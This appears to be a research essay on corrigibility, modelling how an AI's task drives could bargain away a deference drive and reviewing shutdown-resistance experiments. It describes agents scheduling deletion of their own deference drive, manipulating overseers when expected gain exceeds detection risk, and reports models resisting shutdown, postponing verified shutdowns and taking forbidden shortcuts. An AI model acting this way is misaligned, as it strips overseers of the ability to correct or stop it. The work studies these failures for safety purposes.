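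Because the act-based deference drive doesn't care about the future, and a contract covers only later vetoes, other drives can also take its veto without giving anything in return. Suppose that on Monday the task drives propose that the agent resist a correction on Friday, and that the deference drive give up its veto in that case. Signing the contract isn't itself resistance, and the deference drive doesn't care about Friday, so the contract goes through under the rule that treats indifference as consent. On Friday the drive objects, but it has already given up its veto.

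The no-gain proof did not account for this because its last step assumed that any contract adding a chance of resistance makes the deference drive worse off. That is true of a total-based drive, but it is true of an act-based drive only if the resistance would happen immediately.

The task drives could even lead the agent to schedule a change that deletes its deference drive overnight. Nobody has told the agent not to do this, so scheduling the change doesn't resist a correction. By morning, the agent would have no deference drive left to oppose anything.

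A designer can close this gap by counting the agreement itself as resistance. Soares and colleagues' fourth criterion for a corrigible agent, that it preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes, gives some support for this. But it is hard to say which agreements should count. If every act that makes later resistance more likely counts, the drive has to forecast later resistance again, which brings back the problem of the robot in the attic.

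A second example from Hammerton, in *Is Agent-Neutral Deontology Possible?* (2017), suggests a middle course. You and Ethel both want Joe dead. You share a car, and tonight you have to leave the keys in one of two places. If you leave them in one, Ethel will find them first tomorrow and drive off to kill Joe. If you leave them in the other, you will find them first, and you know you are too weak-willed to resist killing him yourself. Hammerton argues that someone who accepts a constraint against killing must give priority to making sure that she herself doesn't kill, so you should leave the keys where Ethel will find them first.

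Putting down a set of keys isn't killing anyone, so on this view the constraint also covers what you do tonight to keep yourself from killing tomorrow. A deference drive could likewise have two levels. The first would rule out resisting now, and the second would favor whichever remaining option led to the least resistance later. A robot with this drive would install the update and refuse both the Friday contract and the overnight deletion. But the second level would still lead it to clean the attic, because doing so isn't resistance and leads to less of it. The example also shows a drawback of caring only about one's own acts, since an agent like this would rather let another machine resist a correction than resist one itself.

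A narrower rule would make the act-based drive object to resisting now and to changes the agent makes to the drive or its veto without the operators' approval. The drive could then refuse the contract and the deletion without forecasting how every task might affect later resistance.

| Proposal | Total-based drive | Act-based drive | Act-based drive with the narrower rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an update that would raise later resistance from two to five | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
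| Promise on Monday to resist on Friday, with no other effect | Refuses | Doesn't object | Refuses |
| Delete the deference drive overnight without approval | Refuses | Doesn't object | Refuses |
| Clean the attic to receive fewer corrections | Prefers it | Has no preference | Has no preference |

The word "approval" matters because the narrower rule lets the agent obey if operators order it to delete its deference drive, so they keep control over the drive itself. An agent with the total-based drive would usually refuse, because it would expect more resistance once the drive was gone.

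The narrower rule still does not cover indirect changes. An agent that never decides to alter its deference drive might still take on years of work that wears the drive down. Designers would have to watch for this from outside, because the drive gives the agent no reason to watch for it.

### Caring about the request

The act-based drive cares about how the agent responds to a correction, even if the response doesn't affect what happens afterwards. Thornley's shutdown theorem assumes that agents have no such concern.

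Thorstad argues that this assumption becomes much less plausible once the agent's history, the full sequence of acts and states, includes the request to shut down. Suppose two histories end in the same way, but the agent tries to prevent the button press in only one of them. If nobody has asked it to shut down, it may have no preference between them. But if both histories begin with that request, an agent that respects human preferences has a reason to prefer the one in which it doesn't interfere, because interfering goes against what the person asked. Similarly, Thorstad's dog prefers a history in which it obeys the command to drop its find to one in which it hears the command and eats anyway.

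This supports the act-based drive more than the total-based one. The dog's preference depends on the request it has just heard, and the dog doesn't need to work out how many commands it will ignore on later walks. But Thorstad compares histories that are alike except for one response. In the update example, blocking the update leads to a history with three acts of resistance, and installing it leads to one with five. An agent that cares about the whole history could still add up the acts in each and block the update. So Thorstad's argument counts against a drive that looks only at the resulting state, but it doesn't rule out a total-based drive.

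Thorstad's other point, that a request to stop is evidence of danger, gives an agent with the total-based drive some reason to comply. He links it to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an approach in which an agent treats what people do as information about what they want. The operators' order to install the update might likewise suggest that the agent has misjudged the update. If the order lowers the agent's confidence in its forecast from 40% to 30%, blocking the update prevents only 0.9 expected acts of resistance and is itself one such act, so even the total-based drive favours installing it.

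However, the agent then complies only because it trusts its operators' judgement enough to doubt its own. A more confident agent would block the update despite the same order, whereas an agent with an act-based drive would not block it however confident it was.

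## Drives with mixed or overlapping concerns

In Armstrong's example, a paperclip agent destroys most of the world before accepting its new goal. A deference drive that values only non-resistance would give the agent no reason to avoid this. A designer could fix this by making the drive value people's welfare as well, but then the task drives could trade with it by offering outcomes that are better for people.

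### The price of a chance of resistance

Take a deference drive that also cares a little about the welfare of the agent's user. Let p be the chance that the agent resists a correction, and let w be the user's gain in welfare over the default, which contains no resistance. The drive's utility is

−k × p + m × w,

where k and m are positive weights. A contract leaves the drive better off if m × w is greater than k × p, or in other words if

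w > (k/m) × p.

The ratio k/m is the drive's exchange rate, the number of units of welfare needed to make up for one act of resistance that is sure to happen. If the ratio is 1,000, it takes 50 units to make up for a 5% chance of resistance. The drive therefore refuses 45 units for taking that risk and accepts 60, which leaves it 10 units ahead.

Suppose the household robot's user is free for one hour a day, and by default the robot spends that hour cleaning. The cleaning drive offers to let the robot help the user with physiotherapy exercises instead, which is worth 60 units to the user. In return, there would be a 5% chance that the robot ignores the next order to stop cleaning. The mixed drive accepts this offer, but a pure deference drive would refuse it however much the physiotherapy was worth to the user, because its m is 0.

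The cleaning drive makes this offer only if it would gain more from resisting than it gives up. Suppose it must give up one unit of cleaning to provide each unit of welfare, and ignoring the order would be worth 2,000 units of cleaning to it. A 5% chance of ignoring the order is then worth 100 units, and the drive can get it by giving up a little over 50. A 1% chance is worth 20 units, and the drive can get it by giving up a little over 10. The drives can trade at any probability if resisting a correction is worth more than 1,000 units to the cleaning drive, because the probability changes what it gains and what it gives up in the same proportion.

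A designer might respond by capping what the task drives can offer. If the cap is 40 units of welfare per occasion, the mixed drive won't accept more than a 4% chance of resistance each time. But if the occasions are independent, the overall chance of resistance grows with each trade.

| Occasions | Welfare paid | Chance of at least one act of resistance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4% |
| 5 | 200 | 18% |
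| 20 | 800 | 56% |
| 100 | 4,000 | 98% |

A cap on the lifetime total would work better, since 40 units in all can be traded for at most a 4% total chance of resistance. Raising the exchange rate also helps, but it would have to be at least 80,000 to keep expected resistance over 20 occasions below 1%. Setting the rate this way requires the designer to know how many occasions there will be. The finite bonus for obedience has a similar problem, because enough extra tasks could outweigh it.

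The default matters here too, because the cleaning drive can't trade help with the exercises if the robot already gives that help by default. A default that is generous to the user and contains no resistance to correction therefore leaves the task drives with less to trade.

But no default can remove the welfare that comes from resistance itself. Suppose the user orders the robot to stop, and the robot expects carrying on to be worth 1,200 units to the user. That is more than 1,000, so the mixed drive favours resisting even though nobody has offered it anything. The 1,200 is the robot's own estimate, and people often correct a machine because they think its estimates are wrong.

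### When the task drive also dislikes resistance

The cleaning drive can also have some concern for non-resistance. Suppose this concern makes a 5% chance of resisting 60 units worse for it. The chance is still worth 100 units to it as a way to get more cleaning done, and the deference drive still requires at least 50 in return. The cleaning drive would end up with 100 − 50 − 60 = −10 units, so it makes no offer.

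| Cleaning drive's own loss from a 5% chance | What is left after paying 50 | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | Yes |
| 40 | 10 | Yes |
| 60 | −10 | No |

The two drives' aversions to resistance add up. The deference drive requires 1,000 units for a certain act of resistance, and the cleaning drive would itself lose 1,200, so they would trade only if resisting were worth more than 2,200. Here it is worth 2,000, so they don't trade, but they would if a correction threatened 2,300 units of cleaning.

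A deference drive that starts to care about welfare becomes willing to give up some deference in exchange for enough welfare. A task drive has less reason to offer that trade if it also cares about deference. Someone who wants a more rounded agent could therefore leave the deference drive alone and add a concern for deference to the task drives.

This protection weakens when there are several task drives. Three drives that each gain 20 units from a 5% chance of resistance could not offer the required 50 separately, but together they could offer up to 60. Of all corrections, shutdown gives the drives the most reason to pool their offers, because it stops every task at once. Any drive that would lose from resistance still has its own veto, so the task drives would have to compensate it as well.

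### A third drive that shares the second concern

If we add a gardening drive that also values the user's welfare, unit for unit, it can compensate the cleaning drive by giving up short slots of garden time while the user is out. Each slot is worth 25 units to the gardening drive and 35 to the cleaning drive.

This time, a 5% chance of resistance is worth only 40 units to the cleaning drive, which still loses 60 if it gives up the user's free hour for physiotherapy. The table compares each drive's outcome with the default, with the mixed deference drive's gains in units of welfare.

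| Deal | Cleaning drive | Deference drive | Gardening drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physiotherapy for a 5% chance of resistance | −20 | +10 | +60 |
| The same, with one garden slot added | +15 | +10 | +35 |
| Physiotherapy for two garden slots, no resistance | +10 | +60 | +10 |

The cleaning drive vetoes the deal unless it includes a garden slot. With one slot added, every drive gains. The gardening drive compensates the cleaning drive with garden time, and the cleaning drive compensates the deference drive with user welfare. The gardening drive gains nothing from the resistance, but it helps compensate for it because the user's welfare is part of the same deal.

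The gardening drive can also trade two slots for the physiotherapy, in which case the agent resists nothing. Every drive gains from this deal too, so vetoes alone don't decide between it and the deal with resistance. The deference drive does better without the resistance, while the other two do better with it. If the drives could randomise between the two deals, Nash's formula would mix them about evenly, and the robot would have roughly a 2.6% chance of ignoring the order.

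A pure deference drive would veto both deals that involve resistance, leaving only the deal with two garden slots, and the user would still get the physiotherapy. In this example, adding concern for the user to the deference drive doesn't help the user, because another drive already has that concern and can trade something other than resistance to satisfy it.

### Harsanyi's theorem

A pure drive can also end up with a price when someone combines it with other drives into a single score. The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 about how a society's preferences relate to those of its members, and it applies equally well to an agent and its drives. It has three conditions:

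- Each drive ranks gambles by expected utility.
- The agent as a whole also ranks gambles by expected utility, using the same probabilities.
- If every drive is indifferent between two gambles, so is the agent. This is a Pareto condition, a rule that ties the group's preferences to unanimous ones among its members.

Under these conditions, the agent's utility is a weighted sum of the drives' utilities, plus a constant. If the agent also prefers any gamble that is better for one drive and no worse for the others, the weights can all be positive.

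The Pareto condition means that the agent's score can depend only on how well each drive does. The agent and each drive are expected utility maximisers, so each values a coin toss between two outcomes at the average of their values. The agent's score therefore has to rise linearly with each drive's utility. A product like Nash's does not. If one outcome gives two drives gains of 1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1, each product is 0, so a coin toss between them should also score 0. But the coin toss gives each drive an expected gain of one half, and the product of those is a quarter.

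For a pure deference drive with utility D = −E[R] and a task drive with utility T, the agent maximises

a × D + b × T,

with a and b both positive and finite. If a is 1,000 and b is 1, the agent resists a correction whenever that gains the task drive more than 1,000 units. It accepts a 1% chance of resistance for anything over 10. The deference drive has no exchange rate of its own, but the agent does, and it behaves like an agent whose deference drive was mixed from the beginning.

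The theorem doesn't show that the drives would agree to this. If the default includes no resistance, the deference drive vetoes any weighted sum that would lead the agent to resist. That veto could hold if the task gains were never large enough to outweigh deference, as in Nayebi's design, which bounds the task reward. It could also hold if the agent didn't maximise expected utility, as when deference has lexical priority, or if the task drive had zero weight, though the agent would then have no reason to do any work.

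The larger risk is that training an agent to maximise one score could give deference a finite weight without any trade between its drives.

### Imprecise exchange rates

An exchange rate can be a range instead of a single number. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley describes someone choosing between careers who cares about love and money. The weight on love ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, and money gets the rest. The person prefers one career to another only if it does better at both ends of that range.

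| Career | Love | Money | Score with love at 0.4 | Score with love at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| A+ | 0 | 11 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

A+ beats A on both scores. B beats each of them on one score and loses on the other, so there is a preferential gap between B and each of them. But if B offered only 6 units of love, its scores would be 2.4 and 3.6, and the person would prefer A to B. With 16 units, its scores would be 6.4 and 9.6, and the person would prefer B to A.

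Another commenter argued that someone in this position should still prefer some gambles to A, such as a 10% chance of A+ and a 90% chance of B. This gamble never leads to anything the person ranks below A and sometimes leads to something better. Thornley answers that the gamble is also better than A at one end of the range and worse at the other, so the person can reasonably have no preference. He adds that the principle behind the objection would make preferences circular.

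A deference drive could have the same sort of range. If its exchange rate ranged from 500 to 2,000 units of welfare for one act of resistance, a 5% chance of resistance would be equivalent to losing 25 to 100 units.

| Welfare offered for a 5% chance | Net gain at a rate of 500 | Net gain at a rate of 2,000 | The drive's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −5 | −80 | Refuse |
| 60 | 35 | −40 | None |
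| 120 | 95 | 20 | Accept |

The drive rejects small offers and accepts large ones, and the veto rule determines how it treats those in between. If it vetoes only contracts that are worse at every rate, it accepts offers of at least 25 units. If it vetoes any contract that is worse at even one rate, the offer must be at least 100 units. The stricter rule still allows ordinary work, because plans that involve no resistance and don't affect the user are exact ties at every rate.

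A drive that chooses arbitrarily inside its gap can also lose welfare over time. It might accept an added 5% chance of resistance in exchange for 30 units of welfare, then later give up 90 units to remove a 5% chance. The chance of resistance would be back where it started, and the user would be 60 units worse off. The Caprice Rule and Petersen's rule prevent this if the agent plans ahead or remembers its earlier choices, but they don't increase the welfare gained in a single trade.

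The two ends of the drive's range behave like committee members who each have a veto, so Wentworth and Lorell's argument for contracts applies to them too. The drive could therefore end up with a more precise rate than its designer intended. Even if it doesn't, only a range with no upper limit guarantees that every finite offer will fail.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

Another way to prevent internal trades for resistance to correction is to give the agent no other goals. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes this for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses. The model's overriding objective would be to empower designated people, its principals, to guide, correct and control it.

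Such an agent can still do useful work by following instructions. It fetches coffee because a principal asked for it, and if the principal changes their mind, the agent has no interest in the coffee itself that would give it a reason to continue. Instructions can also supply ordinary values. A principal could tell the agent to be helpful and harmless towards its users, and could change that instruction later.

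Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects particularly to training an agent to be corrigible and ethical at once. At first, training would probably give the agent only a rough version of ethics. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to protect that goal from change, so the agent might hide and defend the flaws in its ethics, believing this was ethical. Harms thinks the outcome would depend on how heavily the agent weighted each goal and which actions were available, much as in the price formula.

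He thinks corrigibility is different because it doesn't lead an agent to protect it in this way. A mostly corrigible agent will let its principals make it more corrigible, so a near miss in training can be repaired. He also thinks corrigibility is much simpler than human values and so easier to train for. If the agent has other goals as well, they may lead it to resist the repair.

Harms has a similar worry about agents that are corrigible only because they care about what people want. Suppose an agent gives happiness too much weight in its model of what people want. If it told people about the mistake, they could fix it. But by the agent's mistaken standard, people would be worse off after the fix, so it has a reason not to tell them.

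Harms wants a broader drive than deference. His ideal agent studies itself for flaws, reports them and checks that people understand what it is about to do. This broader goal may bring back some of the problems of total-based drives, though. If the agent cared about the total control its principals had during its lifetime, it might block an update today to preserve more of their control later. To avoid this, it would have to value their control over the present decision in particular.

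It is also unclear whether training could produce such an agent. Harms himself worries that an agent learning to be competent will learn to protect itself from interference, which will work against corrigibility. According to a summary of an interview Wilbin recorded with him in October 2025, essentially no empirical work, such as benchmarks or training runs, had followed from the proposal.

### Keeping other values in the agent

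The main argument for keeping other values is that principals can be careless or malicious. Harms accepts that if a principal told a purely corrigible agent to build a biological weapon, the agent would check repeatedly that the principal understood the consequences and then build it. He regards misuse as probably the greatest flaw in his approach. He proposes choosing principals very carefully, and thinks people should abandon the strategy if they can't find trustworthy ones.

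This is a large concession, and a committee of drives may not need to make it. An agent could have a pure deference drive and a separate drive that vetoes causing serious harm. If a principal asks for a weapon and the default is to do nothing, the harm drive can block the task. If the principal then shuts the agent down or retrains it, the deference drive blocks any resistance. Since the deference drive places no value on preventing harm, the harm drive has no obvious way to trade for its consent to resistance.

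That arrangement would stop a principal who gave a dangerous order without thinking it through, but not one determined enough to retrain the agent first. It also depends on distinguishing between refusing a task and resisting a correction, which could be hard when the correction is itself an order to do the task.

Milli and colleagues, whose work Clark discusses in *The Veto Variable* (2026), found that when people are not perfectly rational, an agent that works out what they want and acts on it can serve them better than one that follows orders literally. Clark similarly argues that agents that treat obedience as a goal in itself inherit the errors of the people they obey. This is a good argument for letting an agent question an order, but a weaker one for letting it resist, because the agent may also be wrong about what people want.

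### Human override as a cost

Harms expects competing goals to give an agent reasons to resist. Clark tries to show how general those reasons are. Clark's paper hasn't been peer-reviewed, but its central claim is simple enough to check by hand. According to its declaration on AI use, panels of AI models reviewed the paper over 45 rounds and proposed some of its wording.

Let v be the chance that people override the agent, and L the expected loss to its goal if they do. The prospect of an override then costs the goal

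d = v × L.

A 10% chance of an override that would lose 500 units is an expected loss of 50 units. Other things equal, a lower chance of override is better for any goal. Clark concedes that this is almost true by definition once the conditions are in place. It also doesn't follow that the agent will try to lower that chance, since doing so has drawbacks of its own.

Suppose the agent could try to influence its overseers. The attempt would cost 5 units and have a 60% chance of recovering 40 of the 50 units. It would also have a 2% chance of provoking an override, which would cost 500 units instead of the 50 the agent already expects to lose. In its simplest form, Clark's formula gives

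0.6 × 40 − 5 − 0.02 × 450 = 10,

so the attempt is worth making. If the chance of provoking an override were 10%, the result would be −26 and the agent would do better to comply. Overseers who are good at detecting manipulation can therefore deter it without changing the agent's goal.

A pure deference drive loses nothing when people override the agent and the agent complies, so its loss, L, is zero. A mixed drive that also values helping the user does lose something if the override interrupts helpful work, which gives it a reason to favor fewer corrections even without a trade with another drive.

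Caring about everyone's welfare instead of one user's doesn't solve this. Clark argues that an agent concerned for human welfare wouldn't get rid of humanity, but might still manipulate the few people who can override it. Clark roughly estimates that there are 20,000 such people out of 8.1 billion, or about 2.5 in a million. Even if manipulation destroyed all their welfare, total welfare would fall by only that fraction. A gain of one thousandth of everything the goal could achieve would outweigh the loss 400 times over.

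That calculation depends on adding up welfare person by person and counting only the overseers' loss. It fails if everyone is worse off when nobody can hold the agent to account, or if the agent treats its overseers' autonomy as a side constraint. It also assumes, as Clark acknowledges, that the most the goal could achieve equals the total welfare of the population. Still, it suggests that a deference drive can't rely on a general concern for welfare to protect the people who issue corrections, so the drive itself has to count manipulating them as resistance.

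Clark makes an exception for an agent that expects corrections to do some good. The agent may be unsure of its goal and treat an override as evidence about what the goal should be, or it may be certain of its goal but expect people to catch its mistakes in pursuing it. If oversight lowers the agent's score by 50 units through interruptions but prevents mistakes that would lower it by 80, the agent is 30 units better off with oversight. Clark also excludes agents with incomplete preferences, such as Thornley's, because the argument assumes that a single score can represent the agent's goal.

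Clark conjectures that training by default produces agents with settled goals, which give corrections no such credit, but says that the present evidence, if anything, points the other way. To test whether AI models could reach the argument unaided, Clark gave eight of them its premises without the paper's vocabulary. In most of their answers, six derived both the loss from an override and the incentive to reduce that loss. The premises included that overrides correct nothing, so the test shows that models can follow the argument, but not that any of them has settled goals.

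The exception also changes how large an offer an agent with a mixed drive needs before it will risk resisting correction. Suppose the drive's exchange rate is 1,000, and the agent expects each correction to make the user 300 units better off. Resisting a correction now counts as a loss of 1,300 units, so a 5% chance of resisting counts as a loss of 65, and the agent refuses the offer of 60 that it accepted before. If it instead expects corrections to leave the user 300 units worse off, the same chance counts as a loss of only 35. The agent therefore accepts smaller offers as it becomes more confident that the people correcting it are wrong.

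## Whether deference in trained models has a price

An agent with a pure deference drive that has a veto should accept a correction whether the interrupted task is worth 1 unit or 1,000. If the drive is mixed, the task's value can exceed the drive's exchange rate, so the agent should resist more often as that value rises.

A good test would therefore keep the correction the same, vary how much obeying it sets back the task, and count how often the model resists. But more resistance at larger setbacks wouldn't prove that the drive is mixed. The drive could be pure but weak, so that strong pressure from a task sometimes overcomes its veto. Or the model could have misread the instruction and concluded that its user wanted the task finished. In experiments so far, researchers have recorded what models do and sometimes the reasons they give. They haven't observed a bargain between drives, or shown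 that the models have separate drives at all.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In the best-known experiment, which Schlatter and colleagues ran for Palisade Research, requesting the next maths problem would shut the model down. Thorstad reports that Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to allow shutdown even if it interfered with the current task. The rate fell to 2% when the model was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

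The maths problems were worth the same in both versions, so a fixed price for deference can't explain that drop by itself. The new wording may have changed what the model inferred its user wanted.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* makes this case in detail. The company's interpretability team built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the problem that would shut it down.

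| Condition | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Original instructions, which don't mention shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three conditions.

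In the last row, the model always complies once the task is finished. This could mean that it trades deference off against finishing the task. But finishing the task also removes the conflict between two instructions from the same user, so a model that was only unsure which instruction took priority would behave the same way. When Gemini disobeyed the advance instruction, its reasoning mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. In 89% of those runs, its reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

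The threat of replacement gave the model more to lose but didn't make the task more valuable. The result is therefore evidence against a strong survival drive, but it doesn't show whether the model would have resisted more if the task had been more valuable.

The 100% figure also has two possible causes, because the clearer instructions specified both what took priority and how to comply. The team added the guidance on how to comply after noticing that Gemini sometimes did nothing because it treated inaction as the way to accept shutdown. Some of the earlier non-compliance was probably confusion about the procedure.

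A smaller repeat supports the finding about wording. In BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, a participant in a one-week project ran o4-mini 100 times with Palisade's instruction to allow shutdown and 100 times with wording modelled on Google DeepMind's. The model resisted in about 15% of runs with Palisade's instruction, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's own test, and in none with the other wording. Seeing no resistance in 100 runs is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. Palisade's own attempts at clearer wording didn't eliminate resistance, and Google DeepMind found that they also worked less well in its environment.

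One commenter on the post thought the model recognised that avoiding shutdown would help it finish its task but gave more weight to explicit instructions, and that this explained the results better than ambiguity did. Someone replied that the results required only instruction-following and a narrow motive to finish the current task, not a general tendency towards self-preservation. The commenter answered that this narrow motive was the worry, because the same reasoning applies to almost any task.

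A drive to complete a task can favour resistance without valuing survival, so it matters more here why the instruction takes precedence over the task. If the instruction outweighs the task, a more valuable task could outweigh the instruction, but no task could do so if deference has a veto or lexical priority. An experiment with one set of maths problems can't distinguish these possibilities.

### When the approved route is blocked

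In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) come closer to varying how much a model gives up by deferring. They gave ten models seven computer tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut that the rules forbade in most versions. Each task had eight versions, and each model tried every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

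Only some of the tasks involve anything like a correction. In one, the agent has to pause a software deployment for maintenance, and in another, a cost control is about to stop a training run. Shortcuts in the other tasks include moving money from another team's budget. The experiment therefore tests obedience to rules more than acceptance of correction, but in both cases we can ask whether a model would give up its deference for a large enough gain.

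| Change to the task | Change in shortcut rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Success becomes critical | 0.0 |
| Existential framing added to critical stakes | −0.5 |
| Rules become vague | +4.8 |
| Rules permit the shortcut | +6.2 |
| A permitted shortcut stops being useful | −7.6 |
| The approved procedure no longer works | +15.7 |

In the first result, the models broke the rules no more often when the task mattered more, which seems to match a pure drive. But when the approved procedure worked, they completed 98.9% of the tasks, nearly always by following it, so they gave up almost nothing by obeying the rules. An agent that can earn the full reward honestly has no new reason to cheat when that reward rises from 10 units to 100. The models also took only four shortcuts in the 210 baseline runs, so a small effect would have been hard to detect.

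When the approved procedure was blocked, obeying the rules usually meant failing the task. The models took shortcuts in 37 of 210 runs (17.6%), up from 4. We would expect this increase from a mixed or weak drive, but not from a pure drive with a reliable veto, provided the drive counted the shortcut as resistance. Even so, the models took no shortcut in the other 173 runs.

The most informative experiment would block the approved procedure and vary the stakes. *Instrumental Choices* tested the blocked version only at medium stakes, so we don't know whether more valuable tasks would have raised the rate above 17.6%.

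Misread instructions are a less convincing explanation here. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues audited the 86 runs and confirmed a task-directed shortcut in 83. In 74 of those, the model had tried the approved route first, and in 69 it had opened a document stating the relevant limits. But the audit didn't test whether the model understood the document.

Wording still had a large effect. In a follow-up on the three tasks with the most shortcuts, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the approved route was blocked. A reminder of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, and so did an approved way to report that they were stuck, even though reporting didn't make the original task less valuable.

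### Shutdown requests to newer models

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents doing software work and checked how seven recent models responded. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (problems from real software projects), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (recorded sessions with developers). They varied the request across six wordings and ten positions, giving 63,000 tests across the seven models.

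The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its trusted operator. Continuing to work, postponing, and refusing all counted as non-compliance.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
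| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

These rates are much lower than the worst ones in Palisade's experiment, but the set-ups differ too much for the comparison to show that models have become more deferential.

Compliance varied with the wording of the request, which hints that deference has a price. Models complied most often when the request said that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the work. On SWE-chat, non-compliance was 0.3% for this request and 2.7% for a direct order to stop. Cancellation leaves a task drive with little to gain from continuing, so a mixed drive could explain the difference. But non-compliance was only 0.4% for an emergency halt from a human overseer, which didn't suggest that the task had lost its value. The models may have been responding to the reason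 for the request or to how official it sounded.

The results are no clearer when broken down by the timing of the request. On SWE-bench Verified, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of the recording to 1.2% near the end, where models more often claimed they were nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench 2, it peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end, and on SWE-chat it hardly changed. Position in the recording also doesn't measure how much work remains.

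Some models gave the task as their reason for not complying, putting it ahead of the shutdown request in 12% of non-compliant responses on SWE-bench Verified, 22% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 26% on SWE-chat. Others seem to have misunderstood. In 18.5% of non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone. Kimi took a token-budget warning that told it to stop as a reason to work faster.

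Doubts about who sent the request also mattered. In 39% of non-compliant responses on Terminal-Bench 2, the model called the request suspicious. In an earlier version of the experiment, in which the models could not check a signature, Fable 5's non-compliance on that collection was 23% instead of zero, and Qwen's was 47.5% instead of 11.7%.

An agent that obeys every shutdown request isn't safe, because anyone could stop it. Biyani and colleagues hid unauthorised shutdown requests in files and other data that agents read during a task. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32, while Qwen stopped for none. A deference drive therefore needs a rule about whose corrections count, and a model that ignores an unverified request may be following such a rule correctly.

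Doubt doesn't explain every case. On SWE-chat, 61% of non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the signature was valid. These responses make up less than 1% of all responses in that collection, but they are the best candidates for genuine resistance. In one test, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it hadn't yet submitted a completed fix.

All of these results concern requests the agent has already received. An agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would get a perfect score, and a deference drive that counts only resisted corrections would likewise register no loss.

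### Asking models to trade

A more direct test is to offer models a trade. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) asked eight models to get the highest score they could by choosing 1, 2 or 3, with each number worth that many points. In five of the six scenarios, choosing 3 also carried a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or human oversight, with a severity from 0 to 10. They asked each model 50 times at each severity level and estimated its switching point, the severity at which it was equally likely to take the 3 points or give them up.

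For human oversight, the switching point was 3.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.3 for GPT-4o and 8.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 almost always took the points, however severe the oversight. For shutdown, Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched at 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.5.

A model that gives up points to avoid oversight behaves as though oversight were undesirable, which a pure deference drive gives it no reason to do. But choosing 2 instead of 3 doesn't block or undo a correction. The experiment varied the penalty and kept the points fixed, so it didn't measure how large a reward would make a model resist. The experiment is more relevant to whether trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable, which Clark calls an open empirical question.

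Even this evidence is patchy, since 26 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario showed no detectable trade-off and only 5 showed a smooth change or a clean threshold. Mikaelson and colleagues also told the models that this was the final round, so that avoiding shutdown could no longer help them earn points later. The results didn't fit a simple strategy of maximising points. The experiment therefore gives little support for a stable exchange rate in most models.

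Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) report more orderly preferences in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They also presented each pair in reverse order to reduce the effect of ordering. Larger models answered more decisively across different versions of the same question and had fewer circular preferences. For the largest models, less than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes contained a cycle. Troublingly, some models placed more value on themselves than on humans.

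The finding that larger models have more complete preferences seems to support the claim that agents' preferences become complete. But it doesn't show that drives within the models made contracts, because training could produce a complete ranking directly. It also doesn't show that a model would give up deference for enough of something else, since a complete ranking can put deference above everything else.

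The method may also hide preferential gaps, because a model must answer "A" or "B" even if it has no preference. Mazeika and colleagues fit the answers by giving each outcome x a variable score with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The chance that the model chooses x over y is then

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ converts the result into a probability. It gives 50% when the means are equal and approaches 100% as the mean for x pulls ahead.

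Suppose A+ is slightly better than A, and the model has a preferential gap between C and both of them. If the model answers at random when it has no preference, it will choose C over either one about half the time. The formula can fit this pattern if C has a very large variance.

| Outcome | Mean score | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.25 |
| A+ | 1 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.5 | 100 |

With these scores, the model chooses A+ over A 92% of the time, but A+ over C only 52% of the time and A over C 48% of the time. The gap then looks like noise in the value of C, so a good fit doesn't prove that the preferences are complete.

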